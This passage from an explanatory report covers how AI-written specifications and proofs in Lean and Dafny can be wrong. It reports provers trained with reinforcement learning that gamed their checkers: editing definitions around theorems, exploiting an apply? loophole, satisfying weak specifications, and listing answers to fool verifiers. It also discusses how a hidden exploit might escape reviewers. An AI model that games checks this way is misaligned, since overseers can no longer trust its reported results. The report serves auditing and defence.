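To find gaps in a specification, they recommend negative testing, in which someone deliberately breaks the program and checks that verification fails. Their tool does this by disabling random pieces of code. It needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the IronFleet function, to find a version that no longer discarded duplicates but still passed verification. They also tested the specification by proving that, when combined with the specification of a simple counter, it allowed a single operation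 to leave the counter at any value, which cannot have been intended.

### When a model writes the specification

Language models now write specifications as well as programs. If a model misunderstands the request, it can make the same mistake in both, and the program will then meet the specification.

Some benchmarks avoid this problem by supplying the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models 12,504 specifications and reported success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. Success means that the model's program met the specification, so weak specifications would raise these rates.

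*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests both steps with 161 programming exercises. A model first writes a Lean specification from an English description and proves it equivalent to a hidden, human-written reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. *VERINA* (2025), which introduces a similar benchmark of 189 problems, criticizes CLEVER for assuming that its reference specifications are correct.

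The criticism was justified. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER with three AI agents and found mistakes in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. CLEVER's creators had set out to exclude specifications that allow vacuous solutions, but they reviewed the findings and accepted all of them.

In 48 of the 80 specifications, the mistake was in how the writer expressed a requirement in Lean. The most common mistake, found in 15 specifications, was writing "and" instead of "if … then". For example, a specification might be meant to say that if a list is not empty, the result is its largest element. With "and", it requires the list to be non-empty, so no output is acceptable for an empty list and no program can pass. In another 12, Lean grouped the symbols differently than the writer intended. The other 32 specifications had errors of meaning, most often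 because the writer misread the English, which happened in 21.

Many of the faulty specifications could still be met. The agent using Claude Opus 4.6 proved 104 programs correct against their reference specifications, 34 of which had a known fault. The figures were 33 of 105 for GPT-5.4 and 24 of 77 for Kimi K2.5. The misstatement rate m, the share of accepted proofs that were about a faulty specification, was therefore nearly a third for each agent. It is lower than the 50% error rate in the whole collection because many of the faulty specifications were impossible to meet. The programs proved against faulty specifications may still have been correct, but the proofs did not establish that.

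CLEVER's equivalence test was also faulty, because it counted two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs met both. Suppose one specification is impossible to meet for the empty list, and the other for lists of length 1. No program meets either, so the test would count them as equivalent even if they disagreed about every other list. Sosso and colleagues found two successes that depended on this fault. They recommend comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that meets each one.

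The test can also reject good specifications, because some English descriptions have more than one reasonable reading. Over three rounds, Claude wrote at least one specification that it judged acceptable for 159 of the 161 exercises, but it could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference. The figure of 159 is probably too high, since it relies mainly on Claude's own judgement, though the researchers inspected its work.

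### Testing specifications with wrong answers

A specification can also be tested without a reference. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) start from example inputs with known outputs. They check that each input satisfies the precondition, that its known output satisfies the postcondition, and that a random search finds no other output that does.

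One example is a program that decides whether an array is a rotated sorted array. A draft specification required only that if the program returns "true", the array has this property. For the array [1, 2, 3], the right answer is "true", but the search found that the specification also allowed "false". A program that always returned "false" would have passed. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed the specification. The same search would quickly expose the sorting specification that allows an empty list. But it would give false alarms for tasks with several correct answers, such as finding any route through a maze.

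Feng and colleagues used random testing to find faults in 16 of VERINA's 189 reference specifications and 18 of CLEVER's 161. Sosso and colleagues later found 80 in CLEVER, so the random tests had missed most of them. Nearly all of the 18 were postconditions that allowed too much, the kind of fault the third check is designed to find.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) takes its tests from Codeforces, a programming contest site. It uses both the official tests and "hacks", which are inputs that contestants designed to break other people's incorrect programs. A specification has to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. The paper's illustrative task is to find the first position, counting from 0, of a number k in a sorted array, or to return −1 if k is absent.

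| Mistake in the specification | Test that exposes it | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids repeated numbers in the input | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A program that fails on repeated numbers can pass |
| Allows unsorted input | 3, 2, 3 | A correct program can fail |
| Never allows the answer −1 | k = 24 in the first array | No program can pass |
| Allows any position of k | Position 3 for k = 20 in the first array | A program that returns the wrong position can pass |

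Agarwal and colleagues call a specification incomplete if it rejects something it should accept, and write that a correct program may then fail verification. This is true when the specification rejects correct outputs, but not when its precondition rejects valid inputs. A program that works on all valid inputs also works on the ones the precondition allows, so it still passes. But a program that fails on the excluded inputs may pass too, which makes an overly strict precondition one of the more dangerous mistakes.

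The strongest model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the 581 tasks. Other frontier models scored between 51.1% and 57.8%. Models often failed to specify problems for which they could write a correct program. Adding more tests lowered the scores, and the hacks exposed mistakes that the official tests had missed, so the true success rates are probably lower than those reported. When the team asked a language model to judge the specifications instead, it missed 26% of the failures that the tests had caught.

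A test can also fail because of an error in the evaluation harness, so low scores need checking as much as high ones. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) examined 469 results from VERINA that a harness had not counted as passes. The records showed harness errors in 357 of them (76%) and did not contain enough evidence to confirm a mistake in the specification in the other 112.

Most of these benchmarks use short programming exercises. *FVSpec* (2026) instead turns thousands of property-based tests that engineers wrote for real software into Lean theorems. Each test checks a general property on many generated inputs. These tests are a better guide than exercises to what engineers care about, but a single test usually covers only one property. An engineer who tests that a sorting function returns an ordered list may rely on another test to check that no elements are missing. The program that returns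 an empty list would again satisfy a theorem based on the first test alone.

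## What search and training do to each kind of fault

Few programmers would write a sorting function that returns an empty list, but a search that tries many programs and keeps whatever the checker accepts is much more likely to produce one. The same happens with proofs, even when nobody is trying to cheat.

### Selection without intent

Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal statements are wrong in a way that makes them trivial to prove, and the other 950 are sound. A prover that can solve 2% of the sound statements proves 19 of them, plus all 50 wrong ones, so 72% of its 69 successes are false verifications. A prover that can solve 90% of the sound statements proves 855 of them and the same 50 wrong ones, so false verifications fall to 5.5% of its 905 successes.

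In general, if a fraction w of the statements are wrong and trivially provable, and the prover solves a fraction s of the rest, the misstatement rate among its proofs is

*m = w / (w + (1 − w)s)*

If w is 5%, false successes outnumber real ones when s is below about 5.3%. There are fewer false successes if some of the wrong statements are impossible to prove. If only 10 of the 50 were trivial and the other 40 had no proof, 34% of the weaker prover's successes would still be false.

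AI models usually solve few of the problems on a list of open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures from the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left, all open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two conjectures. Two faulty statements among the 68 could produce the same score. A model gets credit for either a proof or a disproof, so an error that makes a statement false makes it as easy to solve as an error that makes it trivial.

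These statements had more expert attention than most. Fifty came from Formal Conjectures. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the best version where there were several and reviewed every machine-translated statement. But he also picked the problems partly for their difficulty, which lowers s, so any remaining errors would account for a larger share of the successes.

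For the same reason, the errors take little work to find afterwards. In the example, a reviewer can find all 50 trivial statements by rereading the 69 that were proved and can skip the other 931.

### Erdős problem 124

On 30 November, Nguyễn (2025, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*) asked on Lean's public chat whether it was a big deal that Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, had proved Erdős problem 124 by itself. Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm the formal statement, and that the literature might already contain a solution. He added that the proof was very short, which would be unusual for an interesting problem.

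The same day, Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question. But Erdős had asked two versions, and Aristotle had proved the easier one.

In the easier version, d₁, …, dᵣ are whole numbers, all at least 3, and 1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) is at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 give 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is to show that every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power of each number at most once.

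The proof lists all the powers in order. For 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. Under a known result called Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of terms from such a list if the list starts with 1 and no term is more than 1 above the sum of the terms before it. If x is the next term, then for each d the powers of d already listed add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), because the next power of d is at least x. Adding these up over all the d's gives at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

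The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. It excludes the smallest powers, including 1, so the list no longer starts with 1 and this argument fails. The easier version appeared in two little-known problem collections that Erdős published in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder problem and written it down wrongly. As a reason for doubt, he noted that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy solution, so Erdős and his coauthors may have missed it. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as writing that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis".

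Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, believed that his Lean statement expressed the conjecture on Bloom's website, or something slightly stronger. According to these accounts, he was right, and the difference between the 1997 and 1996 versions came from Erdős's own writing, so comparing the Lean with the website's English would not have revealed it. Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine.

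This problem was solved early because a search through hundreds of such problems will solve the neglected and misstated ones first. Bloom had put it on his website without trying to solve it, and he doubted that anybody had thought about it seriously. When Aristotle solved a second problem, number 481, a couple of days later, Bloom said that both were "definitely on the easy end".

Joseph Myers suggested running a prover on everything in Formal Conjectures and reporting all the successes, failures and misformalized statements. Readers would then know how many problems the prover had tried, which an announcement of one success leaves out. On problem 367, Alexeev used Aristotle to complete the Lean proof but took the simpler precaution of writing the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

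### More attempts at a faulty harness

Selection also works on checker faults, and the number of attempts matters more for them than for wrong theorem statements. If the harness accepts a bad proof once in 1,000 attempts, a prover that makes 32 attempts at a problem has about a 3% chance of a false success, and one that makes 128 attempts has about a 12% chance.

Vamshi and Yang (2026) measured something close to this in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. They ran the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the model whose `apply?` proofs its makers' harness had wrongly accepted, on 659 PutnamBench problems. In one set-up the model made independent attempts, and in the other a tree search tried out proof plans and spent more effort on those that had led to accepted proofs. Vamshi and Yang then printed the axioms of every accepted proof and removed the proofs that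 depended on `sorryAx`.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before the audit | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Quadrupling the independent attempts added five apparent solutions, four of which were false. Tree search found more false proofs than independent attempts did, but also more real ones. At 128 attempts, 44% of the proofs found were false without tree search and 43% with it, so these figures don't show that tree search produces a higher proportion of false proofs. Vamshi and Yang don't claim that it does, and each figure comes from a single run.

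They used Lean 4.15.0 and confirmed that theorems proved with the `apply?` trick still depended on `sorryAx` in that version. Their harness relied on compilation and a scan of the source text for `sorry`, but a proof can use `apply?` without containing that word. That is probably why the false proofs got through.

The same audit found no such proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or a Kimina prover, which were tested with the same harness. Goedel-Prover-V2's developers had also trained it with reinforcement learning, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues go too far in predicting that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Their warning is still good advice for someone designing a harness.

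### LongCat-Flash-Prover

Unlike selection, reinforcement learning changes the prover. The model makes many attempts, the harness rewards the ones it accepts, and training makes similar attempts more likely.

A rare trick can spread quickly this way. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 uses a trick that always earns the reward, while honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. If each round of training makes every kind of attempt more common in proportion to its average reward, the odds of the trick grow fivefold per round. The trick makes up 11% of attempts after three rounds, 38% after four and 94% after six. Real training moves in smaller steps, but the trick can still be hard to notice at first and then surge.

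*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), by a team at the Chinese company Meituan, reports such a surge. The team was training a 560-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs when, around step 80, the pass rate on the training problems shot up. The harness checked that Lean accepted the file and that the target theorem had not changed. The model could edit everything else in the file, including the definitions and commands around the theorem.

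The team sorted the model's tricks into nine types. In some, the model changed the meaning of a term the theorem used or added an assumption from which anything followed. In another, it made Lean stop reading before the theorem. In all nine, the kernel correctly checked what it received and the harness misread the result, so none is a kernel bug. Comparator should reject all nine, because each changes the compiled statement, adds an axiom or leaves out the required theorem.

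To repair the harness, the team wrote a parser that compares the structure of the whole submission with the original problem. They resumed training from step 80 with this check in the reward. They then generated proofs for 1,024 training problems with each run, the old and the repaired.

| Check | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 | 715 |
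| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| The rest of the file also passes | 286 | 499 |

Under the old reward, 713 of the 999 proofs that passed the original checks (71%) failed the stricter one. Training with the repaired reward cut this to 203 of 702 (29%). The tricks were still common, perhaps because the second run started from a model that already used them and trained for only 16 more steps. A team that discovers such a fault should therefore also use the stricter check at evaluation, and might do better to restart from a version of the model from before the tricks surged.

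Cheating also displaced real proofs. A model that can earn the full reward with a trick gets nothing extra for finding a proof. The repaired run produced 499 proofs that passed every check, while the old run produced 286 despite training slightly longer.

### Full reward for a weak specification

Training can also lead a model to exploit wrong statements even when the harness works correctly. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Dafny programs. The model received a task description, a specification and an empty function to fill in. It earned a reward of 1 if Dafny verified the program and 0.1 if the program only compiled.

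Tan had anticipated cheating, so the harness gave no reward if the model changed a precondition or postcondition or used certain commands that switch verification off. On 265 problems held back from training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Since a program that only compiles earns 0.1, between 53% and 58% of the programs must have passed verification.

Tan then read the model's answers to five of these problems at successive points in training. The specification for one, Cowbell Packing, required only that the result be at least 0, and the model wrote a program that did nothing but return 0. The specification for another, about the area of a farm, included a function that computed the answer, and the model's program simply called that function.

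Returning 0 doesn't solve the packing task, so anyone who takes Dafny's acceptance to mean that it does is mistaken. The farm program, by contrast, does compute what the specification defines. If that definition is right, the program is correct, and a company that wants working software would accept it. The only mistake would be to credit the model with working out the formula.

Five problems are too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from weak specifications, but Tan's repair gives some idea of how common they were. Claude Opus 4.5 scored all 2,334 Dafny tasks in Bursuc and colleagues' vericoding benchmark for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Only 1,149 tasks passed the filter. Some of the others may have failed only because they were too easy, but the low pass rate is still a reason to be cautious about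 the 82% success rate models achieved on the benchmark's Dafny tasks.

On the filtered tasks, training that also let the model read Dafny's error messages raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The lower figure is more believable, though the filter relied on a language model's judgement and allowed some of the solution to leak.

### The two routes as targets

A model can exploit a wrong theorem statement only on the problem it belongs to. Returning 0 satisfies Cowbell Packing but fails any task with a stricter specification. If 50 of 1,000 statements are trivial, a model can gain at most 50 false successes from them, and someone has to repair each one. A checker fault can produce false successes on all 1,000 problems, but one patch fixes it.

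Training therefore reinforces exploiting a checker fault more readily than exploiting wrong statements, because the same trick is rewarded on every problem where it works. Wrong statements reinforce a common habit only if they share a weakness. For example, a model might learn to look first for a contradiction in the hypotheses, which works on every vacuous statement but doesn't help with a sound one.

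Some faults fall between these extremes. A wrong definition in a shared file can make hundreds of statements trivial, and one correction repairs them all. A model may also be able to exploit a checker fault on only some problems. DeepSeek's model attempted the `apply?` trick on only one of 200 problems in a physics benchmark, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest the model did not know the subject well enough to write the surrounding Lean code.

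A fault that works on many problems is also easier to notice. Meituan's team saw the pass rate jump and investigated. Weak specifications also raised the reward in Tan's experiment, but successful training would have done the same, and Tan had to read individual programs to tell the difference.

Training can exploit only repeatable faults. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested this outside mathematics, on models that had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The researchers could compute the right reasons exactly, so they could train models against deliberately flawed checkers and still measure the true score. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited reasons were enough to settle the decision, so adding irrelevant reasons never lowered the score. That checker's score reached 0.940 while the true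 score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With an exact checker, the true score rose to 0.871. Random errors in the checker mostly weakened learning, since they gave the model no pattern to exploit.

A kernel or harness bug is closer to the first kind of flaw, because it gives the same wrong answer every time. Arunkumar and colleagues could also predict which checkers a model would learn to exploit during training by first testing the checkers on answers of known quality. Someone preparing to train a prover could test its proof checker the same way, using known bad proofs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) searched through ready-made answers for wrong ones that a deliberately buggy arithmetic checker would reward. The search found one within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. It found none against a stricter checker.

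### Does closing one route shift the pressure to the other?

Repairing the harness increases the share of the training signal that comes from wrong statements, even if the model handles them as before. Suppose 50 of Meituan's 1,024 training statements were trivial and the model gave valid proofs of all of them. They would have supplied 5% of the 999 rewards under the old checks, but 10% of the 499 rewards that the retrained model earned under the stricter check.

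It is less clear whether a model that loses one shortcut finds another. Tan's harness blocked changes to the specification from the start, and the model went on to exploit weak specifications. This is consistent with a shift from one shortcut to another, but Tan did not train a second model without the block, so the model might have exploited weak specifications anyway. The LongCat-Flash-Prover results do not answer the question either, because the stricter check compares a proof with its formal statement and does not test whether the statement is right.

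Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) came closest to a controlled test in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They trained two copies of a model on a logic puzzle, which was to find rules that explain which toy trains travel east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The first copy's checker tested answers on the trains in the question, so the model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The second copy's checker renamed the trains first, which made such a list useless. Only the first copy increasingly relied on lists.

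So a stricter check can remove a shortcut while still allowing training to work. But Helff and colleagues measured only this shortcut, and their test would have missed a different one that still worked after the renaming.

They also counted lists in the answers of released models. For GPT-5-mini, the count rose from 0 to 32 and then 84 as they allowed the model more reasoning. All the models together produced 40 lists at the ten easier difficulty levels and 458 at the ten harder ones. Models used the shortcut more often where honest success was harder, which is also where selection does the most damage.

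Training puts more direct pressure on statements when the model being trained writes them. Meituan's team trained LongCat-Flash-Prover to translate problems into Lean as well as to prove them, and used two other language models to judge whether each translation was faithful. Training can exploit judges of this kind too. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that, in an experiment unrelated to proofs, an AI agent learned to fill its answers with complicated code, which led a language-model judge to accept wrong ones. Adding a check on the style of the answers stopped this. No check like this makes a judge of mathematical meaning reliable, so a team that trains a model to write statements should have people inspect a sample of them throughout the run.

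### Has training found a kernel bug?

There appears to be no published account of a training run in which a model found a kernel bug without being asked to look for one. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, LongCat-Flash-Prover and Tan's model all gained from faults outside the kernel. Most people who found kernel bugs with AI in 2026 were looking for them. The Collatz case may be an exception, but it was not a training run.

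One likely reason is that training reinforces only what a model happens to produce. Most of the harness tricks took only a line or two, so a model could find them by chance. Exploiting the kernel bugs of 2026 required carefully constructed declarations, often ones that bypassed the elaborator, and a partly correct attempt earns no extra reward. Once a model has found an easier trick, training also gives it no added reward for finding a harder one.

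This is only weak evidence that models have not exploited kernel bugs during training, because the published audits were not designed to detect them. A proof that exploits a kernel bug can have a clean list of axioms and would pass the audit Vamshi and Yang used. Meituan's parser might reject the unusual code around such a proof, but it would not identify the bug. To look for kernel bugs, a team would have to recheck at least a sample of the rewarded proofs with an independent kernel.

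The first reason also becomes weaker as models improve, because a model that can work out a kernel exploit does not have to find one by accident during training. Daniel Selsam's reports showed in August 2026 that OpenAI's internal models could work one out when asked. Closing the easy routes in a harness would give such a model more to gain from exploiting the kernel.

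## Finding which part failed when an accepted proof looks wrong

An accepted proof can look wrong because it is far too short or because its conclusion contradicts what experts believe. The reviewer then has to find out whether the statement or the checker is at fault. A wrong statement affects one theorem and whatever cites it, while a bug in the checker's kernel casts doubt on every proof the kernel has accepted.

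### Does the contradiction need the hypotheses?

Suppose Lean accepts a proof that every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime. To investigate, the reviewer keeps the hypotheses and replaces the conclusion with False:

`theorem test (n : ℕ) (h₁ : 5 < n) (h₂ : n < 3) : False := by omega`

Lean correctly accepts this too. The new theorem means that no number satisfies both hypotheses, which is true. The original proof was valid, and the fault is in the statement.

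Suppose Lean accepts a proof that every whole number greater than 1 is prime. The same test fails, because 2 satisfies the hypothesis. But the reviewer can apply the theorem to 4 to prove that 4 is prime. Lean can also prove that 4 is not prime, and together the two results give a proof of False that depends on no hypotheses. A consistent logic has no such proof, so a badly worded statement cannot be the cause. Either the proof relies on a bad axiom or the checker accepted an invalid step.

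The same reasoning works for any theorem statement with a known counterexample. In July 2025, somebody published a purported 140-line Lean proof of the Collatz conjecture. A reader quickly noticed that the statement did not exclude 0, which stays at 0 when halved. The statement was therefore false, so no sound checker could accept a proof of it.

The first test can mislead because a broken checker or a bad axiom makes everything provable, including False from the theorem's hypotheses. The reviewer should therefore delete the hypotheses one at a time and check whether the derivation still works. In the example above, `omega` fails when either hypothesis is deleted, so the contradiction comes from the statement.

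Some hypotheses are easy to miss. In the discussion that Grechuk started, Rute warned that a misleading proof could be as simple as "some inconsistent variables put before the theorem". The reviewer should print the theorem's full type instead of relying on its statement in the source file.

### Looking for the step that should not work

If neither test shows which part failed, the reviewer can look for a step that uses something the intended claim would not allow. In the CombiBench problem about periodic words, the proof chooses 0 as a period. This step is valid in Lean, but a contestant could not use it, so the statement is wrong. If a step is invalid even under Lean's definitions, the fault is in the checker or an axiom.

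A reviewer who knows that the final theorem is false can trace the error without reading all of a million-line proof. Either the theorem's own proof is faulty or at least one of the lemmas it cites is false. The reviewer finds a false lemma and checks the lemmas it cites in the same way, until reaching a false lemma that cites only true ones. The amount of work depends mainly on the length of this chain, not on the size of the project. The method is much weaker for an open problem, where every lemma may look plausible.

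A Lean proof may also fail to correspond to the paper it accompanies, which is a separate problem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* that this is true of OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. If they are right, Lean's acceptance is not evidence that the paper's argument works. But the theorem would still be proved, provided that its formal statement is correct, because a Lean proof can use a different argument.

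### Axioms and other kernels

Next, the reviewer prints the axioms the proof depends on. According to the Lean Language Reference, every use of native evaluation up to Lean 4.28 appears as the single axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`, while later versions add a separate axiom for each computation. If the list contains an axiom that the project's author declared, the reviewer should try to derive False from that axiom alone. Rute would not rule out an axiom that states an important earlier result too hard to formalize, but he thinks every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

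A clean axiom list rules out an added axiom but not a bug in the kernel. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had a clean list. According to Rapid7's vulnerability entry *CVE-2026-72844*, the exploit also used none of the usual ways of skipping the kernel's checks, so searching the source for them would have found nothing.

The reviewer then exports the proof and replays it in current versions of several kernels. Lean comes with five kernels, and two of them, con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust), are verified. The table gives the most likely explanation of each result.

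| Result of the replay | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| The same kernel rejects the exported proof in a fresh process | Code in the original project interfered with the first check |
| An old version accepts and the current one rejects | A bug that developers have already fixed, or a new limit |
| The official kernel accepts and another rejects | A bug in the official kernel, or a gap in the other one |
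| A kernel declines, crashes or runs out of time | No evidence either way |
| Every kernel accepts | A wrong statement, a bad axiom or, less often, a shared bug |

The first result occurs with the bug that Patrick Hulin found in July 2026, which worked only inside the kernel's own process. The second result is useful even to someone who knows nothing about kernels. One Lean user applied an accepted lemma about remainders to 0 and 1 and got a proof that 2 and 0 leave the same remainder when divided by 3. The browser version of Lean rejected the code, which suggested a problem with the user's own installation.

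A rejection by a single checker needs further checking, because lean4lean still rejects some valid proofs. Con-leche avoids false rejections by declining to judge proofs it can't handle. In the Lean Kernel Arena, it accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs and rejected none of the 150 valid ones, but it declined to judge three invalid proofs and six valid ones.

### Writing declarations out and shrinking the proof

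If the kernels disagree, the reviewer can print suspicious declarations as ordinary Lean source and compile them again. This sends them through the elaborator, which a metaprogram may have bypassed the first time. The elaborator catches the ill-formed type in the Collatz disproof, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). A script can repeat this process for every declaration in a project and list the failures. Not every failure is suspicious, since Lean's printed output sometimes omits details needed to read the term back, but the reviewer has far fewer declarations to inspect.

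The most convincing evidence of a checker fault is a short proof of False. To get one, the reviewer removes parts of the project, reruns the checker and keeps only what is needed to derive the contradiction. Kiran Gopinathan's reduced version of the Collatz disproof left out the conjecture altogether, so the error could not have been in how the conjecture was stated. If the contradiction disappears whenever the reviewer removes one of the theorem's hypotheses, the problem is instead a vacuous theorem statement.

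### Repairing a statement

When the statement is wrong, the reviewer corrects it and stops counting the old proof as evidence for the claim. The old proof is still worth trying on the corrected statement before anyone looks for a new one. The short proof of Erdős problem 124, for example, worked with or without the extra hypothesis in the Lean version. A proof that relied only on a contradiction will fail, and someone then has to find a real one, which may be very hard.

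If correcting a theorem adds a hypothesis, every proof that cites the theorem must now establish that hypothesis, and Lean reports an error wherever one does not. Lean doesn't automatically find other statements with the same mistake, but searching for similar patterns helps.

### Repairing a checker

When the checker is wrong, its developers patch it, and users recheck every proof that the faulty version accepted. Rechecking takes little time in Lean because the finished proofs are on disk, so no model has to find them again and Lean doesn't have to rerun the tactics that built them. The official kernel averaged about 7 milliseconds per theorem in Mathlib in the Lean Kernel Arena's test. Sutherland reports that nanoda took less than 28 minutes to check the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

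Rebuilding old source code with a new version of Lean can be much more trouble than rechecking a stored proof. Lean 4.33.0 changed a default setting, and some tactics can no longer apply lemmas they used before. A project may therefore fail to compile even though its theorems are fine. Checking the stored proof avoids this problem, as long as the new checker can read the file.

Most proofs written in good faith should pass the recheck, since few could have triggered these bugs by accident. A proof may fail without relying on a bug, because Lean's developers limited numbers in the kernel to 128 MB along with the August repairs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) explains how to raise the limit for the rare proof that needs more.

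Replaying stored proofs repairs only kernel faults. If the elaborator mistranslated a statement, the stored copy contains the mistranslation, so the user has to recompile the source. With native evaluation, the stored proof contains only an axiom asserting the computer's answer, so someone has to rerun the computation after a compiler fix. The newer axiom names make this easier because they identify each computation separately.

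### A bet on whether experts would notice

In September 2026, two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, announced a $256 bet on the forum LessWrong. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof (for instance, of a significant result), it passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and nobody discovers for at least 48 hours that it is flawed. The proof counts as flawed if its statement is subtly wrong or if it exploits a fault in Lean. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

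Max has about eight years of experience with formal methods but does not consider himself a Lean expert. He argues that AI companies have a financial reason to want tasks that a computer can grade, that theorem proving is the best of these, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He suspects that models may already have cheated in Lean, because it is unclear whether OpenAI went looking for all the bugs it reported or came across some during training.

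Max also doubts that reviewers would notice. People are bad at working out what deliberately obscure code does, and hidden instructions can mislead language models. He has learned from his work in computer security not to trust guarantees. He can imagine an innocent-looking tactic that corrupts memory in a similar way to Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells.

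Thomas writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative. He expects more soundness bugs and expects AI models to exploit them. He thinks people will probably catch these exploits quickly, because a fake proof has to look normal however reviewers inspect it. They can trace how Lean processed a declaration, print it, or compile it again from source. Code that interferes with Lean's normal behaviour is also distinctive, and a text search will often find it. A proof that passes comparator has gone through an export file, which cannot run code, so reviewers can load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it safely.

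Thomas, who is betting against Max, himself raises the worry about proof size. He thinks people would easily find an exploit in a short proof, but he calls an exploit in a huge one "a completely different story", since language models can write 100 million lines of code.

Thomas's methods partly address this worry, because a script can apply the same test to every declaration, however many there are. The Collatz exploit would have failed one of his tests. But automatic tests find only the kinds of oddness that someone thought to test for.

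They are also little help with a wrong statement, a possibility that Thomas admits his analysis covers only briefly. Neither comparator nor any metaprogram can check whether 5,600 lines of definitions describe the right finite groups. A wrong statement looks like Max's best chance of winning. Both men recommend being as suspicious of new definitions as mathematicians are of new axioms.

The bet's result is an imperfect measure of the danger. If a flaw exists but nobody finds it within the year, Thomas wins, although that would be the worst outcome. Max and Thomas also agree that a win for Max would signal serious misalignment in an AI model. A deliberate exploit would signal that, but a subtly wrong statement could be an honest mistake, possibly a person's.

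### What has happened since

The nearest precedent is the Collatz disproof, which came before the bet. It passed comparator, and Gopinathan's report came three days after its publication. Max does not count it in his favour, because anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat. By his account, Kumar had found the bug and used it "cheekily" to publicize his company.

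In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote on 3 December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. This is weak evidence against Max's suspicion, since an exploit during a company's training run might never become public.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November was closer to what the bettors had in mind, because it was AI-generated, famous and enormous. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it after about a day. If someone had found a flaw later that week, Max would probably have won. No one had found a flaw by early December, so the bet remains open.

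The episode supports Thomas's faith in the community. Dozens of people compiled the project and obtained the same export file, so corrupted memory on one machine is very unlikely to have affected the result. Several kernels written in different programming languages then accepted the file. Five days later, the 76,000-line version gave reviewers much less text to search for an exploit.

But because the proof was correct, we can't tell from it how quickly experts would have found a flaw. The statement was also less likely than most to be wrong, because it had been in Mathlib before the proof existed. A proof of the Hodge conjecture that came with 10,000 lines of new definitions would be a harder test of whether 48 hours is enough.
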